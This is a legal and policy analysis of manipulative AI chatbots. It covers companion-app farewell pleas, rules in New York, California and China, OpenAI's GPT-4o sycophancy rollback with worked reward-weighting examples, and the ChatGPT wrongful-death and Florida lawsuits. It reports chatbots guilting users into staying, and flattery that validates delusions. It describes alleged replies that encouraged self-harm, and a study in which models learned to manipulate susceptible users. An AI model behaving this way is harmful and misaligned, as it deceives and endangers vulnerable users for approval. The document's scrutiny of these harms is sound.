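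Joshi and colleagues also warn that their definition is wider than the law's, so a pattern on their list may be legal. Legal definitions focus on practices that get people to part with money, data or something else of value, while design researchers also include slow psychological harm.

### One plea under three legal tests

Suppose a user says goodbye to a companion app, and it replies with the plea from the experiment: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The user stays for another half minute, feels bad and goes to bed.

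An unfairness claim against the plea is weakest on substantial injury. Losing 26 seconds is trivial, and the FTC does not ordinarily count emotional impact. The agency can add up small harms, and ten million pleas of that length would take about 72,000 hours of users' time. But it would still have to explain why that lost time is an injury, when people spend far more time watching television they find dull. The case would be stronger if users had repeatedly lost sleep or paid to keep a companion from being "lonely".

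The company would also argue that anyone can avoid the harm by closing the app. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) partly answers this. In the study, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that followed a script of dark patterns. 80 per cent of them never flagged one, and people cannot easily avoid what they do not notice. But the script contained flattery and biased recommendations, not farewells, and people in the liability experiment readily recognised the plea as manipulative. The argument that users cannot easily avoid the harm would be stronger against a chatbot that hints it has one more thing to say than against one that pleads with them to stay.

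The deception case is weak for a different reason, because the plea may not be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The plea is false, since the chatbot will not suffer when the user leaves, and it is probably material, because it changes what people do. But most adults who use an AI companion know what it is, and guilt had no effect in the experiment, which suggests that few participants believed Jessie needed them. The case is stronger if the company aims the app at children or at people whose loneliness makes the claim easier to believe, or if the message makes a factual claim that the user cannot check. Chen and Hiniker point to the FTC's order against the dating company Match Group, after notifications along the lines of "someone likes you" drew people back or into paying. A reader could reasonably take that to mean that a real person was interested. To bring any deception case over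 a chatbot's reply, the FTC would first have to establish that the reply counts as the company's own representation.

Fault is easier to prove in a negligence claim, but harm is harder. Under Learned Hand's test, a company is at fault if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent, and letting people leave costs little. Suppose, with invented figures, that a filter for farewells costs $200,000 a year, the app makes ten million pleas in that time, and one in a million contributes to a mental health crisis that costs $100,000. The expected loss is $1 million, so a careful company would buy the filter. But each of the ten people harmed would have to prove that the pleas were a substantial factor in her own crisis, and negligence law does not usually compensate people for feeling bad for half a minute. The hardest element to prove is therefore that the pleas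 caused a serious injury. A lawyer would do better to present the plea as one part of a long pattern, as Megan Garcia did in her suit against Character Technologies.

### Rules written for companions

American regulators began with a study. On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions and how they limit harm to children and teenagers. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) lists the recipients as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The orders do not accuse any of them of breaking the law.

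According to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots* (2025), the questions cover how the companies make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. The answers could show whether anyone at a company had measured the effect of clingy replies and kept them, which the farewell audit does not show. But Character Technologies is the only recipient whose app was in that audit. The makers of PolyBuzz and Talkie, which had the highest rates, did not receive orders. Such studies can also be slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media companies in December 2020 and did not publish its staff report until September 2024.

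New York's companion law took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a suicide protocol, and a disclosure that the chatbot is AI wherever a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An early version of the bill would have required operators to take steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. Legislators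 removed that provision, so neither state's law directly addresses a chatbot that pleads with a user to stay at the end of a ten-minute chat.

China went further with draft rules on human-like AI, which the Cyberspace Administration of China published on 27 December 2025. Chinese officials had followed the American cases, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Chinese policy discussions frequently cite Character.AI. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, the draft barred providers from making addiction, dependence or the replacement of social interaction a design goal. It also required providers of emotional companionship to offer an easy way out, not to obstruct users who wanted to leave, and to stop promptly when a user asked to leave, whether by button or keyword.

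The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies adopted the final measures on 10 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China and four co-issuing authorities adopted Interim Measures* (2026), and the measures took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that they require safety assessments and steps against addiction, with extra protection for minors and elderly users. The measures apply to services that simulate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction.

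### Goals and features

A ban on addictive goals and a ban on obstructing exits would catch different companies. One company's managers might write in a plan that they want users to feel unable to leave, but their chatbot is too dull to keep anyone. Another company might never think about farewells, yet its chatbot pleads with users to stay in 59 per cent of them. The ban on goals would catch only the first company, and the ban on obstruction only the second, which is the one affecting users.

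The rule about exits is also much easier to enforce than one that requires proof of the company's goal. An inspector can send 200 goodbyes and count how many replies resist them, without seeing any internal e-mails. To prove a goal, she needs the company's plans, tests and staff performance measures, and a careful company will not mention addiction in any of them.

But a rule about features covers only what its drafters thought of. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" kept participants in the conversation longer than any other reply in the experiment, yet it does not plainly obstruct anyone. A requirement for reminders every three hours does not address it at all. A strict rule could also stop an adult from choosing a melodramatic character whose pleading she enjoys, unless it made an exception for users who ask for such a character. A rule that bans certain design goals leaves her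 free to make that choice and can cover tactics not yet invented.

Training may make a company's goals somewhat easier to prove than they were for cigarettes or subscription pages. To adjust a model automatically, a developer has to specify what the adjustment should increase. If that is conversation length or the chance that a user returns, the company has recorded a goal of more use in its own code, even if nobody asked for a chatbot that begs users to stay. More use is not the same as addiction, and the company could say it expected people to stay because they liked the product. That answer becomes hard to maintain once the company's own tests show that users were trying to leave.

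## GPT-4o: sycophancy that came from training on user approval

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered users too heavily. The company also disclosed some of what it had rewarded during training and some of what its staff had noticed before release, information that chatbot companies seldom make public. Dozens of lawsuits now blame ChatGPT for deaths and breakdowns, and many of them concern GPT-4o, so OpenAI's explanations may become evidence.

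### Four days in April 2025

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The following week, it explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had wanted the default personality to feel more intuitive. On 2 May, it published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which acknowledged that besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

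OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write replies, scoring each reply on several reward signals, and adjusting them to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

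Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while".

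OpenAI released the model despite the testers' unease, because the numbers were favourable and users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

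Both accounts come from a company that was under heavy criticism and had strong reason to describe what happened as an honest mistake. The most credible parts are those that hurt the company, such as the missing test and the earlier discussions of risk. The accounts leave out who made the decision and how much weight the new signal received.

Some evidence counts against a deliberate plan to flatter users. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to be sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". Fortune also reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator compared the system prompts from before and after the correction and found wording that might have contributed to the sycophancy.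 If he was right, part of the cause was a written instruction, which is easier to classify as design than a side effect of training is.

### How approval becomes flattery

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her plan to spend her savings on opening a café. One possible reply points out that she has underestimated the rent. Another calls the plan brave and inspiring. Training can favour the second reply without anyone asking for flattery:

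1. The model writes both replies, along with many others.
2. A scoring program estimates how good each reply is and how likely a user is to approve of it.
3. The developer's software combines these scores, using weights that the developer has chosen.
4. It adjusts the model so that the reply with the higher total becomes more likely.
5. After many such adjustments on different questions, the model learns a general habit, which it then applies to plans that have nothing to do with cafés.

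The weights matter a great deal. In this invented example, the main signal slightly prefers the candid reply and users strongly prefer the flattering one:

| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---:|---:|
| Main signal | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| User approval | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Total, with 20% of the weight on approval | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Total, with 30% of the weight on approval | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Once user approval has more than a quarter of the weight, the flattering reply scores higher than the candid one, even though nobody has changed their mind about what a good answer is.

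A small difference in score can produce a large difference in behaviour. In a standard form of this training, the developer penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. If training reaches its optimum, then

new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(d/β)

where d is the flattering reply's score minus the candid reply's, and β is the strength of the penalty. Say the model began by flattering 10 per cent of the time and β is 0.01. With 20 per cent of the weight on approval, d is −0.02 and flattery falls to about 1.5 per cent. With 30 per cent, d is +0.02 and flattery rises to about 45 per cent.

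The user approval rate would also rise, from about 60 per cent to about 74 per cent, so a company that ran an A/B test on the two versions would see an apparent improvement. Something close to this probably happened to OpenAI. Its trial measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, so it could not show what was wrong with that signal.

Well before the update, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, found that agreement with a user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. People, and the models trained to imitate their judgments, sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. The thumbs-up button has the further weakness that users can press it before they know how the advice turns out. The woman with the café plan, for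 example, presses it long before she knows whether the café will survive. OpenAI conceded this weakness in its first account, which blamed "short-term feedback".

### Flattery in experiments

The year before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on the approval of simulated users, who were played by other language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). The models went further than flattery and learned to deceive and manipulate. In therapy-like conversations, for example, they encouraged users who were already inclined towards harmful behaviour to continue it.

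The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the simulated users susceptible to such tactics. The models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while treating the others properly. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad examples, sometimes helped but sometimes produced subtler manipulation.

The experiment used small models from 2024 that had been trained intensively on approval, and no real person took part, so we cannot use it to estimate how often a commercial chatbot behaves this way. But it shows why a company can miss the problem. In a trial with 1,000 users, only 20 would encounter the harmful replies, and those 20 might well press thumbs-up.

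In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared human advisers with eleven models in public use and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often. On forum posts where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer about half the time.

The team also ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, about 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one willing to disagree. Those who got the sycophantic model were 25 per cent more convinced that they were in the right and 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. In the other experiment, which used imagined conflicts, the differences were 62 and 28 per cent. Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality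 and were 13 per cent more willing to use that model again.

Participants reported their intentions after a single conversation, and some may have apologised to their friend the next day anyway. Courts also do not usually compensate people for a damaged friendship. The finding about preference is more useful legally, because it means a company cannot use high ratings to show that flattery did no harm. It also shows why a company might keep a flattering model even if it did not intend to build one.

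Companies can reduce sycophancy. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that its new model, GPT-5, gave sycophantic replies to less than 6 per cent of prompts meant to provoke them, down from 14.5 per cent. But when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, so many people complained of losing the older model that OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers. The 2026 models that Huang and colleagues tested still varied widely in their scores, which suggests that developers differ a good deal in how much sycophancy they tolerate. However, the scores combine flattery with other faults, so they cannot be used to rank the models on sycophancy alone.

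### Whether a reward is part of the design

OpenAI could say that flattery was never part of its design, since it had published a document telling its models not to flatter.

It seems too narrow to treat behaviour as designed only if someone specifically requested it. The developer of a chatbot does not write its replies, so most of the design consists of choosing the training data, the reward signals and their weights. Those choices can produce behaviour the developer did not want, just as a medicine's formula can cause side effects the chemist did not want. If a court counted only requested behaviour as design, less of a product would count as designed when the company relied more on training.

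Employers face a similar problem when they set incentives for staff. In 2016 American regulators penalised Wells Fargo after employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened many accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank had set the targets and paid the bonuses, though it had not told employees to open such accounts. The comparison is imperfect because the employees knew they were cheating and a model has no such awareness, but that difference leaves fewer people to blame besides those who set the incentive.

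Even if the choice of reward is a design choice, the company's fault still depends on what it knew. OpenAI added a user-approval signal to make its model more helpful, much as the maker of the hypothetical bedtime drink added a compound to make it work faster. If OpenAI had measured heavy flattery and released the model anyway, it would have acted knowingly, but no public evidence suggests that it did. If a tester had warned specifically of dangerous flattery, ignoring the warning might have been reckless. The comment that the model "felt slightly off" is much vaguer than the chemist's memo, but the earlier discussions of sycophancy make it harder to dismiss.

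Negligence is the easiest case to make. Published research had linked training on human approval to sycophancy, OpenAI's own rules discouraged sycophancy, and the company was adding another training signal based on approval. A careful developer would have tested for sycophancy before releasing the model to around 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's best defence is that the industry had few good tests for it at the time, and that the company had checked the model in several other ways. To recover damages, an injured user would also have to show that such a test would have caught the behaviour that harmed her.

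From that Sunday, OpenAI knew that this combination of rewards could produce a model that validated doubts and fuelled anger. On 2 May it wrote that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. If it later released another model with the same problem, it could no longer plausibly say it was surprised.

### Intent without a mind

The law could also consider the chatbot's own conduct, instead of looking only for fault in the people who trained it. But many legal rules depend on intent. If an AI system has no intentions, a company could escape those rules by letting software do what a person used to do. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) addresses this problem.

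Ayres and Balkin propose judging AI systems by objective standards. A court might ask whether the system behaved with reasonable care, or treat it as if it intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people and companies that design and deploy the system would be responsible. In their view, nobody should owe less care because they have replaced a human agent with a program. A clinic that would be liable if its receptionist talked patients out of taking their medicine should be just as liable if its chatbot did.

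An objective standard avoids an argument about what, if anything, goes on inside a model. It also fits the GPT-4o episode, in which the behaviour was bad whatever anyone had intended. But treating foreseeable consequences as intended can stretch the idea of intent too far, as the FDA did when it made a similar argument about cigarettes. A standard of reasonable care is better, though courts would still have to decide how much tact to expect from a chatbot, since even a reasonable friend sometimes tells a white lie.

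Other accounts of manipulation require more than a bad effect. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) examine four elements in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to manipulate if doing so increases its reward in training. They discuss intent in terms of how a system behaves, so a court would not have to decide whether the system is conscious. A model that flatters everyone equally may just have a habit, but the models in the 2024 experiment picked out the few susceptible users, which looks much more like pursuing approval.

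The philosopher Michael Klenk (2021) suggests in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulators need not plan to mislead anyone. On his account, they influence people in whatever way works, without caring whether it helps them see good reasons for what they do. That is a fair description of training on thumbs-up ratings alone, because a reply that persuades with good reasons earns no more reward than one that persuades with praise.

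The incentive test is practical because an investigator can check it. She could write 1,000 pairs of replies that give the same facts, one plainly and one with flattery, and run them through the company's scoring program. If the flattering version scores higher in 700 pairs, training clearly tends to produce flattery, regardless of the company's written policies. She could also ask the company to retrain a small model without the approval signal and see how much of the flattery disappears. Both tests would show what the company could have discovered, but not that anyone wanted this result.

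Requiring an incentive for the behaviour would protect companies from liability for a model's occasional strange reply, without letting them rely on their good intentions. On the public evidence, a test that also required human intent would not cover the GPT-4o update. Requiring intent is reasonable when punishing a company, but not when ordering it to stop the behaviour.

### The ChatGPT Product Liability Cases

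The families of people who died, and some survivors, take a broader view of GPT-4o's defects. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve suits from four Californian counties as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). Seven sets of plaintiffs had requested coordination, and OpenAI supported the request. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports thirteen suits, but the judge left one out because nobody had shown that its parties received proper notice.

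Five of the first eight cases concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, only two of whom were minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Four cases include a claim of negligence per se, in which breaking a protective statute itself counts as carelessness. Across the coordinated cases, plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

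The first eight complaints blame the same features: lasting memory of intimate details, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, pressure to keep talking, and constant availability. Sycophancy is only one of these alleged defects, so a jury could find that it contributed to an injury without finding that it would have been enough on its own.

Adam's parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed the best-known case. Their *First Amended Complaint* contains seven claims. Two are for strict liability, over the design and the missing warnings, and two are for negligence on the same grounds. None of these four requires proof that OpenAI wanted to hurt anyone. The other three concern unfair competition, wrongful death and the claims Adam himself could have brought.

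Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to confide in it. The complaint alleges that by the end, ChatGPT was discouraging him from letting his family discover his plans and had offered to draft a suicide note. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see".

The parents allege that this followed from deliberate choices. On 8 May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced an older rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm. It instead instructed the model to give users a space to feel "heard and understood", and not to change or quit the conversation. In February 2025, OpenAI removed self-harm from a list of disallowed content and instructed the model to take extra care instead. The complaint attributes both changes to a desire for engagement.

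A company that didn't care about engagement might also have made the first change, because someone in distress may feel rejected if a chatbot refuses to talk. The same passage of OpenAI's published rules also told the model to encourage users to seek support and to give them crisis resources. The wording is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI made the change to increase engagement, but much better evidence that it foresaw conversations like Adam's.

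The complaint also notes that after the February change, Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April, and his messages about self-harm increased tenfold. The change may have contributed, but if his condition was getting worse, he might also have written more, and more darkly, under the old rules. To separate the two explanations, the parents would need data on how other distressed users behaved before and after the change.

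### OpenAI's defences

In its answer of 25 November 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). Adam had also told the chatbot that he had repeatedly reached out to people around him. These facts count against the claim that the chatbot simply encouraged him, but they also suggest that it detected signs of danger more than 100 times and continued the conversations. A jury would want to know what ChatGPT wrote after each referral, and whether anyone at OpenAI saw the pattern.

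OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused the product, since its terms bar people from using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. PC Gamer found this defence hard to believe. In product liability law, misuse generally protects a maker only if it was unforeseeable. OpenAI had written instructions for conversations about suicide, and it mentions in its account of the April update that it tests models' answers on the subject, so it will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen such conversations.

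OpenAI's strongest factual defence is probably causation. It says that Adam had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT. As in K.G.M.'s case, an earlier vulnerability would not defeat the claim, but his parents would have to prove that the chatbot was still a substantial factor in his death, which the chat logs may help them do.

The main legal defence is that ChatGPT is a service, which would defeat the strict liability claims. The families answer that OpenAI made design choices that favoured emotional intimacy over safety. Developers also argue that courts cannot easily apply tests for design defects and safer alternatives to a model's output, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). That concern is reasonable for a single reply, but less convincing for a tendency that the developer can measure in two versions of a model.

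### Rulings up to December 2026

Judge Murphy's February order also paused all twelve cases until a permanent judge took over, and barred further argument over whether the claims were legally sound. Judge Ethan Schulman has since taken charge. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August he approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs and warned its members to work together. By then Microsoft was also a defendant.

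In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly supported his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate's suit is one of the twelve state cases, while his estate sued separately in federal court. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal suit because the state cases would not resolve all of its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He ruled on which court should hear the dispute and did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

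The state group had grown to 33 cases by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The newest plaintiff it mentions is the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in Lebanon in April 2026. The father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised death. Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still undecided. Eight state attorneys general had filed their own suits against OpenAI in October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

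### The previous version as a safer design

Plaintiffs in design cases often have to propose a hypothetical safer product and hire an expert to testify that it would have worked. Someone harmed by the April update to GPT-4o during the few days it was in use could instead point to the previous version, which did the same job for the same users and which OpenAI restored in about a day. That version would be a strong example of a reasonable alternative design, provided that it would have answered the plaintiff more safely.

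The April update does not help Adam Raine's parents, because Adam died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before its release. The model that OpenAI restored may have been "more balanced" than the update, but that does not mean it was safe. It was presumably close to the one Adam had been using, which his parents say was itself dangerously sycophantic.

Adam's parents could instead point to the older refusal rule, which was clearly feasible because OpenAI had used it from 2022. The company would answer that refusing to talk might leave suicidal users without help, and a jury would have to weigh the harm to those users against the harm to people like Adam. A better alternative might let the conversation continue but have the model stop discussing methods, repeat its offer of help and alert a human when someone describes an attempt. The parents would need evidence that this design was feasible by early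 2025.

California makes this somewhat easier for the parents. Under its risk-benefit test, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The parents also argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). This second test doesn't require them to offer an alternative design. Ordinary customers may know little about how a chatbot works, but they probably don't expect one used for homework to help a child with a suicide note.

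### Whether a jury may hear about the rollback

Federal and Californian courts differ in how far they exclude evidence of later safety improvements. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars such evidence when a party offers it to prove negligence, culpable conduct, "a defect in a product or its design", or the need for a warning. A party may still use it for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes this.

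California's rule is narrower. Section 1151 of its Evidence Code bars evidence of later repairs only when it is offered to prove "negligence or culpable conduct". In Ault v. International Harvester (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that plaintiffs can therefore use such evidence in strict liability cases. The manufacturer had switched the vehicle's gearbox from aluminium to a stronger metal after the plaintiff's accident. The court doubted that a mass manufacturer would risk many more lawsuits by leaving a defect in place just to keep evidence of one repair from a jury.

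Neither rule clearly covers the rollback, because both concern measures that would have made the earlier injury less likely, and undoing an April update could not have helped Adam, who never used it. OpenAI could object that the episode is irrelevant to his death and would unfairly prejudice the jury. His parents would reply that it shows how quickly the company could change the model's personality once it wanted to. They would also want to use the sentence about having discussed sycophancy "for a while" as evidence. If those discussions began before April, they bear directly on what OpenAI knew while Adam was using the model, but the parents will need the dates and the names of the people involved.

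In the Soelberg case, the rollback came about three months before the deaths, so the rules about later repairs do not apply to it. Lawyers for either estate could use the rollback, and OpenAI's two explanations, to show that the company had been warned about models that validate a user's fears. The rules would matter for safeguards that OpenAI introduced after the deaths, such as the parental controls it launched in September 2025. Parental controls would probably not have helped a grown man, but other later changes might have. The mother's estate could offer such a change in state court as evidence of a defective design, but the son's estate, which is suing over the same events in federal court, generally could not.

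A company's investigation of what went wrong may be easier to use as evidence than its repair. Several federal appeals courts have held that Rule 407 covers remedial measures but not the investigations that led to them. On that reading, OpenAI's explanation of its reward signals could be admissible even if its promise to test for sycophancy was not.

The Raines bring both strict liability and negligence claims, so a California judge might let jurors consider a later safeguard when deciding strict liability but tell them to ignore it when deciding negligence. Jurors may find that hard to do. If the court decides that ChatGPT is a service, the strict liability claims will fail, and the plaintiffs will lose the Ault exception too.

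## State lawsuits against OpenAI: from chat logs to alleged purpose

A state suing OpenAI under its consumer protection law usually doesn't have to connect ChatGPT with a particular death or breakdown, as the families suing the company do. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to bring such a case against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is an unusually direct attempt to infer what a chatbot's maker wanted from what the chatbot writes.

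### How Florida reaches "purposeful"

Florida makes the argument in a passage about how OpenAI profits at its users' expense. All of it is allegation. In logical order, the steps are these:

1. ChatGPT agrees too readily. The Washington Post analysed 47,000 conversations and found that it told users "yes" around ten times as often as "no".
2. With one user, Allan Brooks, it agreed in 86 per cent of its communications and flattered him in 91 per cent.
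3. It calls itself "I", imitates emotion, and suggests further things to talk about.
4. Longer conversations give OpenAI more training data, sell more expensive subscriptions and raise the company's market value.
5. OpenAI therefore designed ChatGPT to keep people talking "by any means, regardless of truth".

Florida makes its argument in a different order. It writes "This is purposeful" straight after the passage about ChatGPT's human manner, five paragraphs before it gives the figures for Brooks. By then it has already called sycophancy a design feature. Elsewhere it is less certain, writing that making ChatGPT act like a friend is reckless "at very best" and wilful at worst.

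Florida's complaint supports the word "designed" partly by quoting people who study users. Anne Maheux, a psychologist, says such systems are "designed to be sycophantic", and Kristen Fuller of the Addiction Center says AI "is designed to keep users hooked". Nothing in the complaint suggests that either has seen how OpenAI trains its models, though they may well be right about the effects on teenagers.

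One quotation in Florida's lawsuit is out of place. After describing how ChatGPT allegedly helped Adam Raine plan his suicide, Florida writes that this capacity "is exactly what Defendants designed ChatGPT to do". As evidence, it cites a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that a new model could do more "with less guidance". Brockman was praising GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a year after Adam died, for its ability to work out the next step in an unclear problem.

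### Ten yeses for every no

The ten-to-one ratio of yeses to noes in the 47,000 conversations is hard to interpret without knowing what people asked. If someone types "Can you shorten this e-mail?", the right answer is yes. Suppose that 1,100 replies begin with a yes or a no, and that 1,000 of them are yeses. ChatGPT may have wrongly agreed only ten times if the correct answer was yes in 990 cases, but it wrongly agreed at least 300 times if the correct answer was yes in 700.

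The useful measure is how often ChatGPT says yes when the right answer is no. Florida quotes some bad examples from the same conversations, including a claim that school shootings are "a perfect tool for the deep state". These examples show that ChatGPT sometimes endorses nonsense, but not how often.

The sample is also a problem because the Post used conversations people had shared online, and people may be more likely to share a chat that pleased or amazed them. A random sample of private chats could give a higher or lower ratio. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' study of sycophancy had a better design because it compared models with human advisers on the same questions. A court would want a similar comparison here, or at least the same count for an earlier version of ChatGPT and for its competitors.

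### One man's logs

Brooks had not finished high school. He was discussing mathematics with ChatGPT when, according to Florida, it told him he had "pierced the veil" and was saying what advanced thinkers were only beginning to whisper. It then persuaded him that he had broken modern cryptography and that a security agency was probably watching him. When he asked whether it was role-playing, it said no. After several weeks he discovered that none of it was true.

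Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, produced the figures of 86 and 91 per cent from Brooks's logs. They describe what happened to Brooks quite well but are a poor guide to ChatGPT in general, since we know about his conversations only because they went so badly wrong. If the same method found agreement in 80 per cent of ordinary long conversations, 86 per cent would be unremarkable. If it found 40 per cent, Brooks's case was unusual, and OpenAI's lawyers could call him an outlier. Neither result would establish what the company wanted.

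The logs are more useful for a negligence claim. Adler used measuring tools that OpenAI had developed with MIT researchers and published in March 2025. If an outsider could run them on one man's chats, OpenAI could presumably have run them on a large sample to look for users in the same state. A plaintiff could argue that a careful company would have done so.

Florida also cites the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant. He allegedly asked ChatGPT whether he could fly if he jumped off a nineteen-storey building believing that he could, and it told him that he would not fall if he "truly, wholly believed" it. That reply is appalling, but it is hard to see how it serves a plan to keep customers, since a customer who acted on it would probably die. Replies like this are better explained by a model having learned to agree with whatever it is told than by a commercial strategy.

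### Reasons to keep talking

Florida claims that ChatGPT "consistently" prolongs conversations, and gives some vivid examples but no count. In one, Darron Lee, a former American football player suspected of stabbing his girlfriend to death, allegedly asked whether puncture wounds could come from a fall. ChatGPT answered, then invited him to describe the wounds' number, depth and position so that it could check his account.

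An offer like that has the form of an engagement hook, but a helpful assistant, like a doctor or a plumber, often needs to ask for details. To tell which it is, an investigator could check whether the first answer was complete without the follow-up, how often users accept such offers, and whether they get anything useful when they do. Florida's case would be much stronger if OpenAI had instructed the model to end replies this way or had rewarded it for longer conversations.

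The state itself offers an innocent explanation for ChatGPT's human manner when it writes that ChatGPT uses first-person pronouns and imitates emotion "because it predicts that is how a human would respond". A model trained on human writing will say "I" unless somebody trains it not to. OpenAI chose to leave this behaviour in, and a court may hold it responsible for that choice, but OpenAI could have made it without wishing to deceive anyone.

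The revenue motive is weaker for ChatGPT than it was for Instagram. Meta can show more advertisements to a teenager who keeps scrolling, but each extra reply from ChatGPT uses computing power that OpenAI must pay for, and a subscriber pays the same monthly fee however long they talk. Florida argues that long conversations push people towards more expensive plans and supply training data. In one striking example, ChatGPT allegedly told Brooks that he needed the paid version to work out his theory, and he bought it at once. If OpenAI's records showed that ChatGPT recommended subscriptions more often in conversations like his, that would be much better evidence of purpose than the company's general interest in revenue. In Grokster, the Supreme Court thought a similar motive insufficient on its own.

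### What the pattern is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable this agreement and flattery would be if OpenAI had aimed to hook people than if it had not. The main rival explanation is that OpenAI trained its models partly on users' approval, and users approve of agreement. Such training would produce most of the behaviour Florida describes, even if OpenAI had no aim to hook people.

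The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the initial probability that OpenAI made ChatGPT flattering to keep people talking, regardless of any harm to them, is 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. The chance of seeing heavy agreement is 90 per cent if OpenAI did this and 70 per cent if it only trained ChatGPT on approval. The ratio of those two chances is about 1.3, so seeing heavy agreement raises the probability to 24 per cent.

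Florida's other observations add less evidence than they seem to. Agreement, flattery, warmth and a tendency to prolong conversations probably come from the same training, so a model with one of these traits is likely to have the others.

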